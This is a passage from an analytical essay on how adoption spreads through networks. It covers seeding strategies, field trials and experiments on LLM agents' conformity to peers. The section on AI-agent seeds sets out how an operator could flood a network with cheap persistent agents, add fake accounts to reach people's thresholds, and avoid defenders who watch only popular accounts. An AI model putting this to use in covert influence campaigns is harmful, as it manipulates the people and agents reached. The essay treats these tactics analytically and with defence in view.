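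Mønsted and colleagues fitted a simple and a complex contagion model to the retweets. The simple model counted every tweet a user saw, while the complex model counted only how many different bots those tweets came from. The complex model fitted the data better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

The experiment didn't record which tweets people had seen, so the analysis assumed a probability that a follower sees any given tweet. The complex model fit the data better than the simple one at every value tested, though only slightly better below 10%. A bigger weakness is that followers chose how many bots to follow, and people who follow many unknown accounts back may also retweet more readily. The simple model also treated all followers as equally persuadable. It predicted too few retweets after a handful of exposures and too many after a lot of them, as you would expect if a minority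 retweet almost anything and the rest hardly ever retweet. The experiment supports premise 1, since automated accounts got people to repeat new content, but it is at best suggestive evidence that several sources reinforce each other.

Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, have much stronger evidence on that point. They used a marketing campaign in a network of 48 million mobile phone users, whose ties they inferred from three months of calls and text messages. The campaign encouraged randomly chosen customers to share a coupon for mobile data, so it was a matter of chance whether someone had one encouraged friend or two. Similarity between friends therefore can't explain the difference between those two groups.

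The main analysis covered about 2.5 million people. Having one friend who redeemed the coupon raised a person's chance of redeeming one within a week by about 1 percentage point, and having two raised it by about 6. If the two friends' influences were independent, the increase would be only about 2 points. The estimate for two friends is imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly 3.6 to 8.4 points), but even the low end is well above 2. Lee and colleagues also found that reinforcement was stronger when friends had more contacts in common, which gives clustered ties an advantage beyond the number of sources they provide.

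The experiment randomised encouragement, not redemption, so these figures depend on Lee and colleagues' assumption that encouraging someone affected that person's friends only by leading that person to redeem the coupon. The assumption would fail if people who were encouraged talked about the offer without using it. A cruder check that counts encouraged friends also supports reinforcement, with an effect of 0.07 points for one encouraged friend and 0.40 for two.

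The experiment measured only the step from the first customers to their direct contacts, so it can't show which kind of network would have carried the coupon furthest. Reinforcement requires a person to have at least two contacts who have adopted, which is unusual early in a spread. If two friends each independently have a 10% chance of redeeming a coupon, there is only a 1% chance that both do. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, moderate reinforcement produced a growth curve much like that of a simple contagion, so the number of adopters alone isn't enough to tell which kind of contagion it is.

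A sixfold difference is far more than the doubling that Wan, Riedl and Lazer had thought rare, and two of the three worked on both studies. But 6% is far below the near-certain adoption that makes clustering most useful. People in the phone network had about 65 contacts on average. For that number of contacts, the formula for random networks gives a minimum *p*₁ of about 1.6% if adopters are influential for one step and 0.8% if they are influential for two. The measured 1% lies between these values. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes that everyone has the same number of contacts, but it suggests that single ties came close to sustaining the spread unaided.

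Some customers also posted their coupon codes in an online community, where strangers could use them. Lee and colleagues identified four such codes, which people redeemed 10 to 50 times as often as the others, and had to exclude them from the analysis.

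## Choosing where a spread starts

On the ring of 1,000 people who each adopt once two contacts have, seeding members 1 and 2 converts everyone, while seeding members 1 and 500 converts nobody. Premise 3 therefore depends on where the seeds are as well as on the network. The seeding problem is to find the members who would give the widest spread, on average, for a given number of seeds. Computer scientists call this influence maximization. They took it up with marketing in mind, where a company wants to give a few free samples to the customers who will bring in the most others.

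There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten people out of 1,000, so nobody can check them all to find the group that would start the widest spread. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, proved that finding the best group is NP-hard in two standard models of contagion, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They also proved that a simple "greedy" method comes reasonably close to the widest possible spread. It starts with the member who would cause the widest spread alone, then repeatedly adds whichever member increases the total most until it has chosen the required number.

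Suppose Ana can reach ten people, Ben can reach nine, and Cho can reach five. Ana also reaches eight of Ben's nine, but none of Cho's five. Choosing the two members with the widest reach gives Ana and Ben, who together reach 11 people. The greedy method chooses Ana and Cho, who reach 15.

### Why the greedy method works

The method relies on diminishing returns: a new seed must add no more to a large set of seeds than it would to a smaller set within it. If *σ*(*S*) is the expected number of adopters when the seeds are the set *S*, then for any larger set *T* that contains *S*, and any new seed *v*,

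*σ*(*S* + *v*) − *σ*(*S*) ≥ *σ*(*T* + *v*) − *σ*(*T*).

Kempe and colleagues proved that simple contagions meet this condition. In their model, each new adopter gets one chance to persuade each contact, and a weighted coin toss decides whether it succeeds. The result is the same if we toss all the coins before the spread begins and delete every tie whose toss failed. Each seed then converts everybody it can reach along the remaining ties. A new seed adds only the people no other seed reaches, and the more seeds there are, the fewer such people remain. This is true however the coins fall, so it is also true on average.

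The guarantee follows from diminishing returns. If there are *k* seeds to place, adding all *k* seeds from the best possible set at any point would close the gap between the current spread and the best one. Because returns diminish, at least one of those seeds would close at least 1/*k* of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After *k* choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the best spread. This bound is 25% for two seeds and 35% for ten, and it never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%. The greedy method achieves at least 63% of the best possible spread, minus a small allowance for estimating each spread by simulation.

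Kempe and colleagues tried the method on a network of 10,748 physicists who had written papers together. In one of their models, it converted about 18% more people than choosing the physicists with the most contacts. Many of those physicists were close to one another in the network and so influenced the same people. Choosing well-connected people can even be worse than choosing at random. When each tie had a 10% chance of passing on influence, one well-chosen seed reached almost a quarter of the network, and further well-connected seeds added hardly anyone. With more than 12 seeds, random ones did better than well-connected ones.

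### Two seeds that need each other

The 63% guarantee also holds when each member adopts once a threshold share of their contacts has adopted, but only if the thresholds are unknown and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. Each adopting contact then adds equally to the chance that the member adopts. *On the Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks* proves a more general rule that Kempe and colleagues had conjectured: if every member's response has diminishing returns, the whole spread does too.

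A fixed threshold of two breaks this rule, because a person's first adopting contact has no effect and the second makes them adopt. On the ring, a single seed persuades nobody, so it remains the only adopter. A second seed within four places of the first shares a contact with it. That contact adopts, and the spread then reaches all 1,000 people. The second seed therefore adds 999 adopters, although it would have added only one by itself.

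The greedy method would still find this pair, because the gain appears as soon as the second seed is added. It can fail if people need three adopting contacts. Suppose everyone on the ring knows five neighbours on each side. Three seeds in a row would convert the whole ring. But after the first choice, every possible second seed adds only itself, so the method could place it anywhere. If the first two seeds are more than ten places apart, no third seed can convert anyone else, and the method ends with three adopters instead of a possible 1,000.

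Kempe and colleagues proved that when thresholds are fixed, no quick method can have a useful guarantee, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP. Their proof uses a network in which a very large group adopts only after every member of a smaller group has, so seeds that fail to reach even one member of the smaller group lose nearly all of the possible spread. This matters for AI agents because the S-shaped curve that Banerjee and Moghaddas measured has increasing returns in its lower part.

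### A few more random seeds

Finding good seeds requires a map of the network, which can be expensive. *Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2018) cites an estimate of about $190,000 and more than eight months to survey the networks of 120 Indian villages. The paper therefore examines how many extra seeds would make up for not having the map.

Their simplest example is a network shaped like a star, with one hub and a large number of people who know only the hub. Each person has a 50% chance of passing news on to each contact. If the hub is the seed, half the network hears the news on average. A random seed is almost certainly not the hub and has only a 50% chance of informing it, so the expected audience is half as large. But popular people are easy to reach because they know so many others. With six random seeds, the chance that at least one informs the hub is 98%, so the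 expected audience is about 98% of what it would be if the hub were the seed.

The effect also appears in networks that aren't stars. In simulations on networks of Chinese rice farmers, six random seeds did nearly as well as five central ones. According to the version published in 2025, for simple contagions on a broad range of random networks, either a few more random seeds beat the best possible choice of seeds, or even the best choice doesn't spread far.

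Akbarpour and colleagues warn that random seeding does badly when people need more than one adopting contact before they adopt. In the same star, if everyone needs two, even seeding the hub persuades nobody, since the others have no second contact. Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence "Paradox"*, argue more generally that targeting well-connected people becomes less effective as a network's ties concentrate around a few of them, especially for behaviour that needs a lot of reinforcement.

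Random seeds can still start a spread under thresholds, but it takes many more of them. On the ring with a threshold of two, someone with a map of the network needs only two seeds, while a random pair has a 0.8% chance of being close enough to start a spread. The chance that some pair is close enough rises to roughly 50% with 14 random seeds and about 98% with 30.

### Friends and clusters

A cheaper way to find well-connected people is to choose members at random, ask each to name their friends, and seed one of those friends. The method works because popular people appear on many lists. If the average number of contacts is *z* and its standard deviation is *s*, a friend has on average

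*z* + *s*²/*z*

contacts, provided that popular people are no more likely than others to know one another. Households in the Honduran villages described below had 7.7 close connections on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2. By this formula, a friend's household would have about 11. The method also scatters the seeds, which avoids the overlap that Kempe and colleagues found among well-connected physicists.

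Scattering the seeds may be a mistake for complex contagions. Guilbeault and Centola (2021), in *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions*, argue that the usual measures of centrality lead to the wrong seeds because they count any chain of ties as a path. A long tie between members 2 and 500 cuts the distance between them from 249 steps to one, but a contagion that needs two sources can't spread through that tie alone. Guilbeault and Centola instead measure distance only along wide bridges, and call a member central if such paths lead quickly to the rest of the network. The best place to start may be a tightly knit group whose members aren't especially popular.

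### Two farmers in each village

*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct field test of these ideas. The researchers worked with the government of Malawi to teach pit planting, a way of growing maize in shallow pits that hold water. Hardly anyone in the area used the method, and it raised yields by about 44% among the farmers they trained. Government advisers trained two farmers as seeds in each of 200 villages, and the researchers randomly assigned 50 villages to each of four ways of choosing those farmers. The table shows the results after three years for the 141 villages with data.

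| Choice of the two seeds | Average contacts of each seed | Villages where anyone else adopted | Adoption among other farmers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best pair if people need two sources: both central | 17.5 and 13.4 | 85% | 11% |
| Best pair if one source is enough: one central, one further out | 16.6 and 6.7 | 73% | 8% |
| Best pair for two sources, using only the location of homes | 9.5 and 6.3 | 73% | 9% |
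| Advisers' own choice | 13.3 and 9.8 | 54% | 7.5% |

Two central seeds did fairly clearly better than the advisers' choice at getting anyone else to adopt, but it is much less clear that they got more people to adopt. Their 12-point lead over one central and one outlying seed could easily be chance (*p* = 0.24). Popularity can't fully explain the results, since the seeds chosen by location had fewer contacts than the advisers' seeds but seem to have done better.

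Beaman and colleagues think that many farmers needed to hear about pit planting from two people. Their simulations predicted that, if one source were enough, the practice would spread beyond the seeds in 85% of the advisers' villages by the second year. It spread in only 42%, closer to their prediction for farmers who needed two sources. They also compared farmers who knew both seeds with farmers elsewhere who knew two untrained people whom the same method would have picked. After a year, knowing both seeds raised the chance that a farmer knew how to plant in pits by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for knowing one. The evidence on adoption is weaker. In the second year, knowing both seeds raised adoption by 3.9 points and knowing one raised it by 1.2, but this difference may be chance, and there was little sign of it in the third year.

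No village in the experiment had randomly chosen seeds, and none had more than two seeds. The experiment is therefore good evidence that placement matters when seeds are scarce, but it doesn't show how many untargeted farmers would have matched two central ones.

### Friends of random households

*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports a trial that varied the number of seeds. It covered 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. Health workers visited the seed households every month for 22 months to teach them about the care of mothers and babies. Depending on the village, they visited 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 75% or 100% of households. The seeds were random households in half the villages and friends of random households in the other half. Afterwards, Airoldi and Christakis measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude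 and practice in everyone, including people no health worker had visited.

The researchers estimated what share of households had to be seeded for a village's results to be statistically indistinguishable from those of villages where every household was seeded. Seeding friends required a smaller share than seeding at random for 34 of the 117 outcomes, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for how many visits had actually taken place, seeding friends required a smaller share for 93 outcomes, but the average difference fell to 2.9 points.

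Even these modest figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because each average seems to leave out the outcomes for which choosing friends did no better. The programme also had no clear effect on the seeds for 84 of the 117 outcomes, and it is easy to match a fully treated village when the treatment did little. For households without visits, which are the better test of spread, the saving was about 1.5 points across 113 outcomes.

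The trial is stronger evidence that influence can travel beyond the first contact, as premises 2 and 3 require. Of 44 practices, such as how families treat diarrhoea, 11 spread to the seeds' direct contacts and 10 showed effects from households two or more steps away. Those effects followed nearly two years of home visits, so a single message might not travel as far.

Other trials also favour seeding through the network. Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues (2022) found in *Algorithms for seeding social networks* that this approach substantially increased the adoption of a health measure in urban India, with part of the increase coming from people who were not seeds. In an earlier trial in 32 Honduran villages, Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015) found in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change* that friends of random people were more effective seeds than the best-connected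 people, who were no better than random seeds.

### How much the type of contagion explains

In theory there is little conflict. Adding a few random seeds makes up for not placing them carefully if one source can persuade people, but placement matters much more if people need to hear from several sources. The field results only partly fit this pattern.

One reason is that the trials used very different numbers of seeds. If 5% of households are random seeds, a household with eight contacts has a 6% chance of knowing at least two of them. If 30% are seeds, the chance is 74%. Most households then have two sources however the organisers pick the seeds, so where the seeds are placed would matter little for a complex contagion. In Honduras, the gain from seeding friends was indeed largest when few households were seeds. Practices also improved more than knowledge as the share of seeds rose, as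 one would expect if people need more reinforcement to change what they do than to learn a fact.

But if practices need several sources, scattering the seeds among friends should have helped them less than it helped knowledge. It helped with 13 of 44 practices and 20 of 68 measures of knowledge, almost the same proportion. Friends may make good seeds for reasons other than their position, such as being more persuasive, or many of the practices may not have needed much reinforcement. Settling this would take a trial that compares clustered, scattered and extra random seeds for the same behaviour, and nobody has run one yet.

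### When the seeds are AI agents

In all these trials, the seeds were people who already belonged to the network, and someone had to persuade them first, which is hard. In Malawi, only 30% of the trained farmers used pit planting in the first year, even with a small gift for doing so. An AI agent, by contrast, can start promoting something as soon as its operator tells it to.

Seeding a network with AI agents also takes little effort, which undermines the assumption that seeds are scarce. On the ring, a map of the network reduces the number of seeds needed from 30 to 2. That reduction matters much less when each seed is a copy of the same program than when each is a farmer who needs training. Thresholds still make random seeding inefficient, but this may no longer protect the network if seeds are so easy to add. *Network hubs cease to be influential* (Rossman and Fisher, 2021) also finds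 that well-connected seeds lose their advantage once even a little advertising reaches people from outside the network.

The standard model of simple contagion gives an adopter one chance to persuade each contact, but an AI agent can keep trying. Ten independent attempts with a 1% chance each have the same overall chance of success as one attempt at 9.6%. In the physicists' network, a seed brought in about three others when each tie had a 1% chance, whereas at 10% one good seed reached thousands. For repetition to make that difference, every adopter would have to be as persistent as the seeds, which is more plausible in a network made up mostly of AI agents than in one made up mostly of people. Persistence also doesn't help with people or agents who won't adopt until they hear from a second source.

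The theory takes the network as given, but an operator can supply a second source by adding new members. Someone who has ten contacts and adopts once 18% of them have would be persuaded by two of those contacts. Two new accounts wouldn't be enough, because they would make up only 17% of the person's 12 contacts, so the operator would need three. If the person already had 100 contacts, the operator would need 22. New accounts also have to get others to listen to them, and on Moltbook, following another agent rarely meant being followed back.

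Finally, the operator's agents can hold a fixed position, while a human seed may lose interest or change sides. This difference matters little in models where nobody gives up what they have adopted. Kempe and colleagues show that when people can change back, the timing of seeds matters as well as their location. A seed that never changes its position can then win the same people back repeatedly.

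*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* tested such a seed by putting an AI agent with an unchangeable opinion in the most-followed position in each of five small networks of other agents. In the four sparser networks, 69% to 83% of the others moved noticeably towards its opinion, depending on the model. In the densest, only 22% to 52% did. We would expect this difference if agents had share-based thresholds, but there was only one dense network, and the agents' starting opinions depended on their distance from the persuader. Because the persuader always had the most-followed position, the experiment doesn't show whether a different one would have worked better.

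Watching only the most-followed accounts is therefore risky for a defender. It should work reasonably well for detecting simple contagions, which tend to reach popular members quickly wherever they start. But a complex contagion may start among obscure members who all hear from the same few new accounts, each of which may look insignificant alone. The warning sign would be the overlap between these accounts' audiences, which a defender can see only by knowing who is exposed to whom.

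Akbarpour and colleagues point out that stopping a spread, as with vaccination, can require targeting central members even when starting one does not. A defender with only a few monitors to place therefore has to consider the structure of the network, which an operator with enough cheap agents may be able to ignore.

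## How a single AI agent responds to its peers

The models of spread described so far depend on how likely a member is to adopt given how many of its contacts have. Researchers can measure this probability directly in an AI agent. They write a prompt describing the agent's situation, change only the number of contacts who have adopted, and record how often the agent adopts at each number. The measured probabilities form the agent's response curve.

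The simplest method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. After 200 queries, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points. Researchers who can see a model's internal scores need to ask only once. A language model scores every word it might write next, and the scores determine how likely it is to write each one. If the scores for "adopt" and "decline" are *a* and *d*, the chance of "adopt", leaving all other words aside, is

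1 / (1 + *e*^(*d* − *a*)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points for "adopt" gives 88%.

### Four posts and two million queries

Baumann and Starnini used the counting method on the small open model mistral:7b. They told it that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement, showed it a short political post, and added that *m* of the *k* peers it followed supported the post. They then asked it to answer yes or no to whether it would reshare the post. They covered 147 values of *k*, up to 155, which took about two million queries for each post.

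In the full curves, an agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about six or seven of them had, depending on the post. With 152 contacts, it took 12 to 18. So an agent with more contacts needs more of them to share first, but a smaller proportion.

The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. The table gives the chance that such an agent shares the post after one contact has shared it. It also gives Baumann and Starnini's calculation, based on the curves, of the percentage of agents that must be seeds for the post to reach half of a 1,000-agent network. Two of the networks are random, one with an average of two contacts per agent and the other with five. The third has an average of about six and a few very well-connected hubs.

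| Post | 1 of 2 contacts has shared | 1 of 3 has shared | Seeds needed, two contacts | Seeds needed, five contacts | Seeds needed, with hubs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Migration must be limited." | 41% | 20% | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 4% | 2% | over 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 69% | 23% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 100% | 82% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

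The two posts about migration differ by one word, but an agent with two contacts was ten times as likely to share the milder one. The post about guns is the only one that needs fewer seeds in the sparsest network than in the others. Most agents in that network have so few contacts that one contact who shares the post makes up a large part of what they see, and one is usually enough for them to share this post too. By Watts's cascade condition, each new sharer in this network prompts about 0.8 more, compared with at most 0.33 for the other posts. Because 0.8 is below one, the spread from a single seed would die out, but 16 seeds in 1,000 are enough for the post to reach 73% of the network. Nobody has tested whether a reworded post about guns would spread as easily.

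### Why an average curve fails

Measuring one curve and using it for every agent would take much less work. Baumann and Starnini tried this by averaging their curves, with equal weight for each number of contacts that occurs in a network. In the network with hubs, 71% of agents have three to five contacts, but the average gives the rare agent with 150 contacts as much weight as the hundreds of agents with three. Agents with ten or more contacts are 11% of the population but account for 94% of the weight in the average.

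These well-connected agents share a post after a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared it, so the average makes agents look too easy to persuade. For "Migration must be limited", the average curve reaches 50% when a fifth of an agent's contacts have shared the post, but the curve for agents with three to five contacts reaches 50% only when 37% to 46% have. Based on the average, any of the four posts should take over the network from seeds making up 1% of it or less, but the true figure is between 4% and 13%.

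Giving more weight to common numbers of contacts only reduced the average error in predicted cascade size from 14% of the network to 9%, across the twelve combinations of post and network. The average curve can also predict too little sharing. In the sparsest network, it puts the chance of sharing the post about guns at 45% when one of three contacts has shared it. The measured chance is 82%, so the curve misses a large cascade that does happen. Because the direction of the error changes with the post, no standard correction can fix it.

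A response curve measured in one large group does even worse. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the curve of an agent with 155 contacts. When they treated it as a response to the share of contacts, every post took over every network from the smallest seed group they tried, but when they used the number of contacts instead, the posts hardly spread at all.

Using a separate curve for each number of contacts solved the problem. Baumann and Starnini ran full simulations in which the model made every decision, with 100 cascades for each number of seeds. The mean-field calculation described earlier predicted the final sizes and tipping points well, although two of the posts spread slightly earlier than expected. As they acknowledge, this is unsurprising, since their agents remember nothing and see only the post and the two numbers, so the curves capture everything that could affect the decision.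 The failure of the averages is more informative, because it would recur with any agents whose response depends on how many contacts they have.

### What makes a claim easier to accept

Banerjee and Moghaddas read the probabilities directly from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is smaller still. Their claims were forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston, which a model can't know from its training. They told the agent how many of its ten peers had accepted the forecast and that the others had not weighed in. The resulting S-shaped curves differed mainly in their threshold, here the number of accepting peers at which the agent's chance of accepting reaches 50%.

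Agents needed more peers to accept less plausible claims. When Banerjee and Moghaddas repeated the experiment on a version of Mistral 7B, the agent needed 2.1 peers to accept a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. The Qwen model needed three peers to accept a plausible forecast if they were professional meteorologists, but 9.4 if they were known for spreading rumours. Telling the agent that Boston was having a heat wave or a cold snap made it harder to convince of 22°C.

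Personas, the descriptions of character that an agent receives in its instructions, had the strongest effect. Agents with a credulous persona accepted even implausible claims after one peer had accepted them, while agents with a sceptical persona never accepted any claim. In most of the experiments, the persona was a reasonable person who tends to accept what enough trusted peers accept, unless it is clearly false. This comes close to instructing the agent to have a threshold, so we can't infer from these curves how an agent would behave without such an instruction.

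They do show that an operator can make an agent immune to its peers with a sentence or two. But a model that never yields to its peers also can't learn from them. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that when models faced a unanimous group, instructions that made them better at resisting wrong answers also made them worse at accepting right ones.

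Banerjee and Moghaddas argue that plausibility, source and persona all work through a single factor, how well a claim fits what the agent already believes. They measured thresholds for all 27 combinations of three claims, three sources and three personas, and found that a single pattern accounted for 98% of the variation. But before calculating this figure, they subtracted each claim's average threshold. If source and persona each added a fixed number of peers to the threshold, all three claims would then show the same pattern, and the figure would be 100%. So we would expect a figure this high from separate influences that add up, whether or not the model compares claims with its beliefs. A more useful finding is that the curves had nearly the same shape once shifted to a common threshold, so one number per condition is enough to describe them.

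Banerjee and Moghaddas then connected 30 agents, each with about six contacts, and seeded 12% of them with a forecast of 36°C. Averaged over 100 runs for each type of network, the claim reached 67% of agents in clustered networks and 43% in random ones. The second model showed a smaller difference, 83% against 65%. This supports the idea that agents can spread claims as a complex contagion, but the researchers chose a temperature at which the claim might or might not spread. When a claim is plausible enough to convince everyone, or too implausible to convince anyone, the network's structure can make little difference.

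The simulation also rescaled each agent's contacts to a total of ten, so an agent with three believers among its six contacts responded as if it had five among ten. Baumann and Starnini's results suggest that this shortcut is unreliable. It probably affects the size of the cascades more than the comparison between the two kinds of network, since agents had similar numbers of contacts in both.

### How a consensus outlasts the pressure behind it

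Lock-in occurs when a consensus persists after the pressure that produced it has gone, and it bears directly on premise 4. To study it, Banerjee and Moghaddas had to let agents abandon a claim as well as adopt it, so they measured a second curve, the retention curve. They told the agent that it currently believed the claim and that some number of its ten peers still accepted it while the rest had dropped it. They then asked whether the agent would keep or abandon the belief.

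Suppose an undecided agent adopts a claim once seven of its ten contacts believe it, but a believer gives it up only when fewer than three do. If five contacts believe the claim, an undecided agent stays undecided and a believer keeps believing. To start a consensus, someone has to raise the share of believers to 70%, but to end it, they have to bring the share below 30%. Between those levels, what the group believes depends on its history, which physicists call hysteresis.

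Banerjee and Moghaddas put pressure on the agents through a committed minority, a group that never changes its position. They raised its size in steps from zero to 40% of the agents and then lowered it back to zero. Belief in the forecast spread as the minority grew, and it stayed at 100% even after the last committed agent was gone. They measured the difference between the rising and falling paths by the area between them, which was 0.067 for a forecast of 22°C and 0.252 for 45°C. The implausible 45°C forecast needed a much larger minority to become established, but belief in it was just as stable afterwards.

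This is a fairly easy test for a consensus to pass. Once everyone believed the claim, each agent heard that all its peers still accepted it, and no agent argued against it. Only the top end of the retention curve, where all ten peers agree, mattered on the way down. Even agents with identical adoption and retention curves would have kept believing the claim, as long as unanimous peers nearly always persuaded them. The agents also never learned the actual temperature in Boston. The experiment shows that these groups don't drift back when left alone, but not how much opposition or evidence it would take to dislodge a false consensus. The lower part of the retention curve would be the place to start on that question.

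### Pressure in both directions

*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) measured how readily an agent reverses a position it already holds. The researchers told Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had previously answered yes or no to a question about green energy, compulsory vaccination or responsible AI, and what percentage of its ten peers had given the opposite answer. They repeated each case 30 times. The rate of reversal again followed an S-shaped curve as the percentage of opposing peers rose. Gemini generally kept its answer until a large majority disagreed, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, tested on some of the same questions, tended to switch when 40% to 50% disagreed.

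The share of peers that had to disagree before an agent changed its answer depended strongly on the direction of the change. On questions about attitudes, such as whether its feeling towards green energy was positive, Gemini switched from yes to no once 63% of its peers disagreed, but from no to yes only at 93%. On questions about values, switching from yes to no took more disagreement (85%) than switching from no to yes (63%).

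Mehdizadeh and Hilbert interpret this as a hierarchy of commitments that echoes human psychology. A simpler explanation may be that some of the switches returned the model to the answer it would have given alone, since the researchers had assigned its earlier answer. A model trained to deny having feelings would readily switch from saying it has them to denying them, and would resist switching back. Comparing the thresholds with the model's answers when it has no peers and no assigned position would help settle this.

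The thresholds help explain the results when Mehdizadeh and Hilbert put 100 agents in a network and asked one of the questions about attitudes. When 80% started with no, all ten networks they tried became unanimous within about five rounds. When 80% started with yes, three of the networks never became unanimous, including the one in which every agent was connected to every other. On this question, Gemini switched from yes to no when 55% of its peers disagreed, but from no to yes only when about 95% did. In the fully connected network, each agent in the minority saw 81% of the others disagree, which was enough to switch it from yes to no but not from no to yes.

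### Memory, arguments and reasoning

In all these experiments, small or older models were given a stated number of peers and had to reply with one word. Agents in use today read what their peers write, reason before they reply and can look back at their earlier actions. Newer experiments have added some of these features, usually one at a time, with large effects.

Agents can be much less likely to give in to their peers when they remember their own earlier answers. In *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), an agent completed a factual statement that it was known to get right, and then three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. A curve measured on agents without memory could therefore greatly exaggerate how easily a cascade would spread among agents that remember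 their answers.

A single peer seems to have more influence when it explains its answer. A lone peer that only asserted a wrong answer moved Ni and Zou's agents at most 10% of the time. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) let an agent read one peer's answer together with an explanation. They tested seven open models on tasks such as deciding whether a sentence was sarcastic, and scored influence from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete shift to the peer's answer). Most pairs of models scored above 0.5. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because judging sarcasm leaves more room for doubt than recalling a capital city. Still, a claim that needs several sources when agents see only how many peers support it might spread from a single source when they read a good argument for it.

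Confidence did not protect an agent from its peers' influence. Google's Gemma 27B gave the same answer nearly every time when asked alone about sarcasm, yet its influence score was 0.89. Laustsen and colleagues also found that between 7% and 15% of exchanges, depending on the task, left the agent more attached to its original answer. Threshold models cannot represent this effect, because in them a contact who adopts never makes adoption less likely.

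Reasoning reduces conformity but doesn't eliminate it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the answers of seven peers, who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when they had to answer at once, and 6.7% when they first reasoned step by step. Reasoning probably helps most on questions whose answers a model can work out. Hashemi and colleagues reviewed such experiments and found that, on these questions, reasoning made models better at both resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones, but that there was still a trade-off between the two on questions that depend on obscure facts.

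Soffer and colleagues also found that models respond to who their peers are as well as how many there are. They assigned the models to a meaningless "blue" group. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time when it was also blue and 4.2% when it was green. Reasoning shrank this gap to about three percentage points.

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used the setup closest to an ordinary conversation. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds and could see the last five rounds. When one agent was instructed to argue for a false answer, 44.8% of the others ended up giving that answer in private, compared with 0.6% when there was no such agent. This is good evidence for premise 1 where the contacts are agents. When three agents were instructed to argue for the false answer, another agent's chance of switching to it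 in a given round was 9% if none of its ordinary peers had switched and 66% if at least five had.

That steep rise may not show how agents respond to their peers, because Huang and colleagues observed the number of converted peers instead of setting it. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, so a question on which the model was easy to mislead would produce many converts and a high rate of switching even if the converts influenced no one. This is the same problem as in the example of Joey and the bridge. Researchers could avoid it by scripting the peers and choosing how many of them argue for an answer.

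I expect some of these findings to hold for stronger agents. Researchers should still need to measure each agent in its actual surroundings, since this follows mathematically whenever the agent's response depends on those surroundings. Agreement among peers should also still move agents, as it did in every one of these studies. The thresholds will almost certainly change, because they vary so much with the model, the wording and the persona. We don't know whether the response remains S-shaped when agents read arguments from several peers, and therefore whether clustering would still help. Nobody has measured a retention curve for agents that remember why they accepted a claim.

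### Is it belief?

Baumann and Starnini measured sharing, which is a behaviour. Banerjee and Moghaddas describe their measure as belief, but in their simulations a program outside the model stores the record of who believes what. The program gives the model the statement "You currently believe this claim" and then prompts it to decide whether to maintain that belief. The model retains nothing from one question to the next, so "adoption" is a safer word than "belief" for agents like these.

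An agent may also go along with a group for reasons that have little to do with the truth. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked models to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room, a question without a right answer. Four of the six models followed their peers more often when the ballot was public than when it was anonymous. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, gave most agents in a group a private objection to a policy and found that 64% to 94% of them, depending on the model, didn't voice it in discussion. These agents had instructions to fit in, but 52% to 92% still conformed when the instructions were removed. A response curve could therefore partly reflect compliance.

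Huang and colleagues found the reverse. They used a belief probe, which repeatedly asks an agent a fixed question to measure its position separately from what it writes to others. With three agents arguing for the false answer, the others gave that answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When Huang and colleagues asked for the agents' own view, 86.4% of the false answers stayed the same, which suggests that the agents weren't just summarising the discussion. The paper defines "private belief" as the answer an agent gives from its current context. That definition is probably the right one, but it leaves open whether the answer would outlast the conversation.

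Ni and Zou examined models' internal activity. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to link the church to Spain and Spain to Madrid. In the experiment, scripted peers might all answer "Rome" instead. When agents adopted the wrong answer, the researchers could often still detect the original country inside the model, even though nobody in the conversation had mentioned Spain. They call this a represented premise and explicitly not a belief. When they artificially strengthened it, agents running on the two Qwen models returned to their original answer, but those running on Gemma did not, so a model can represent a premise without relying on it.

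These results are compatible because the settings were so different. Ni and Zou chose facts that each model knew and had peers merely state an answer, while Huang and colleagues let agents argue at length, often about obscure facts. Pressure without argument probably produces mostly compliance, and sustained argument probably changes more.

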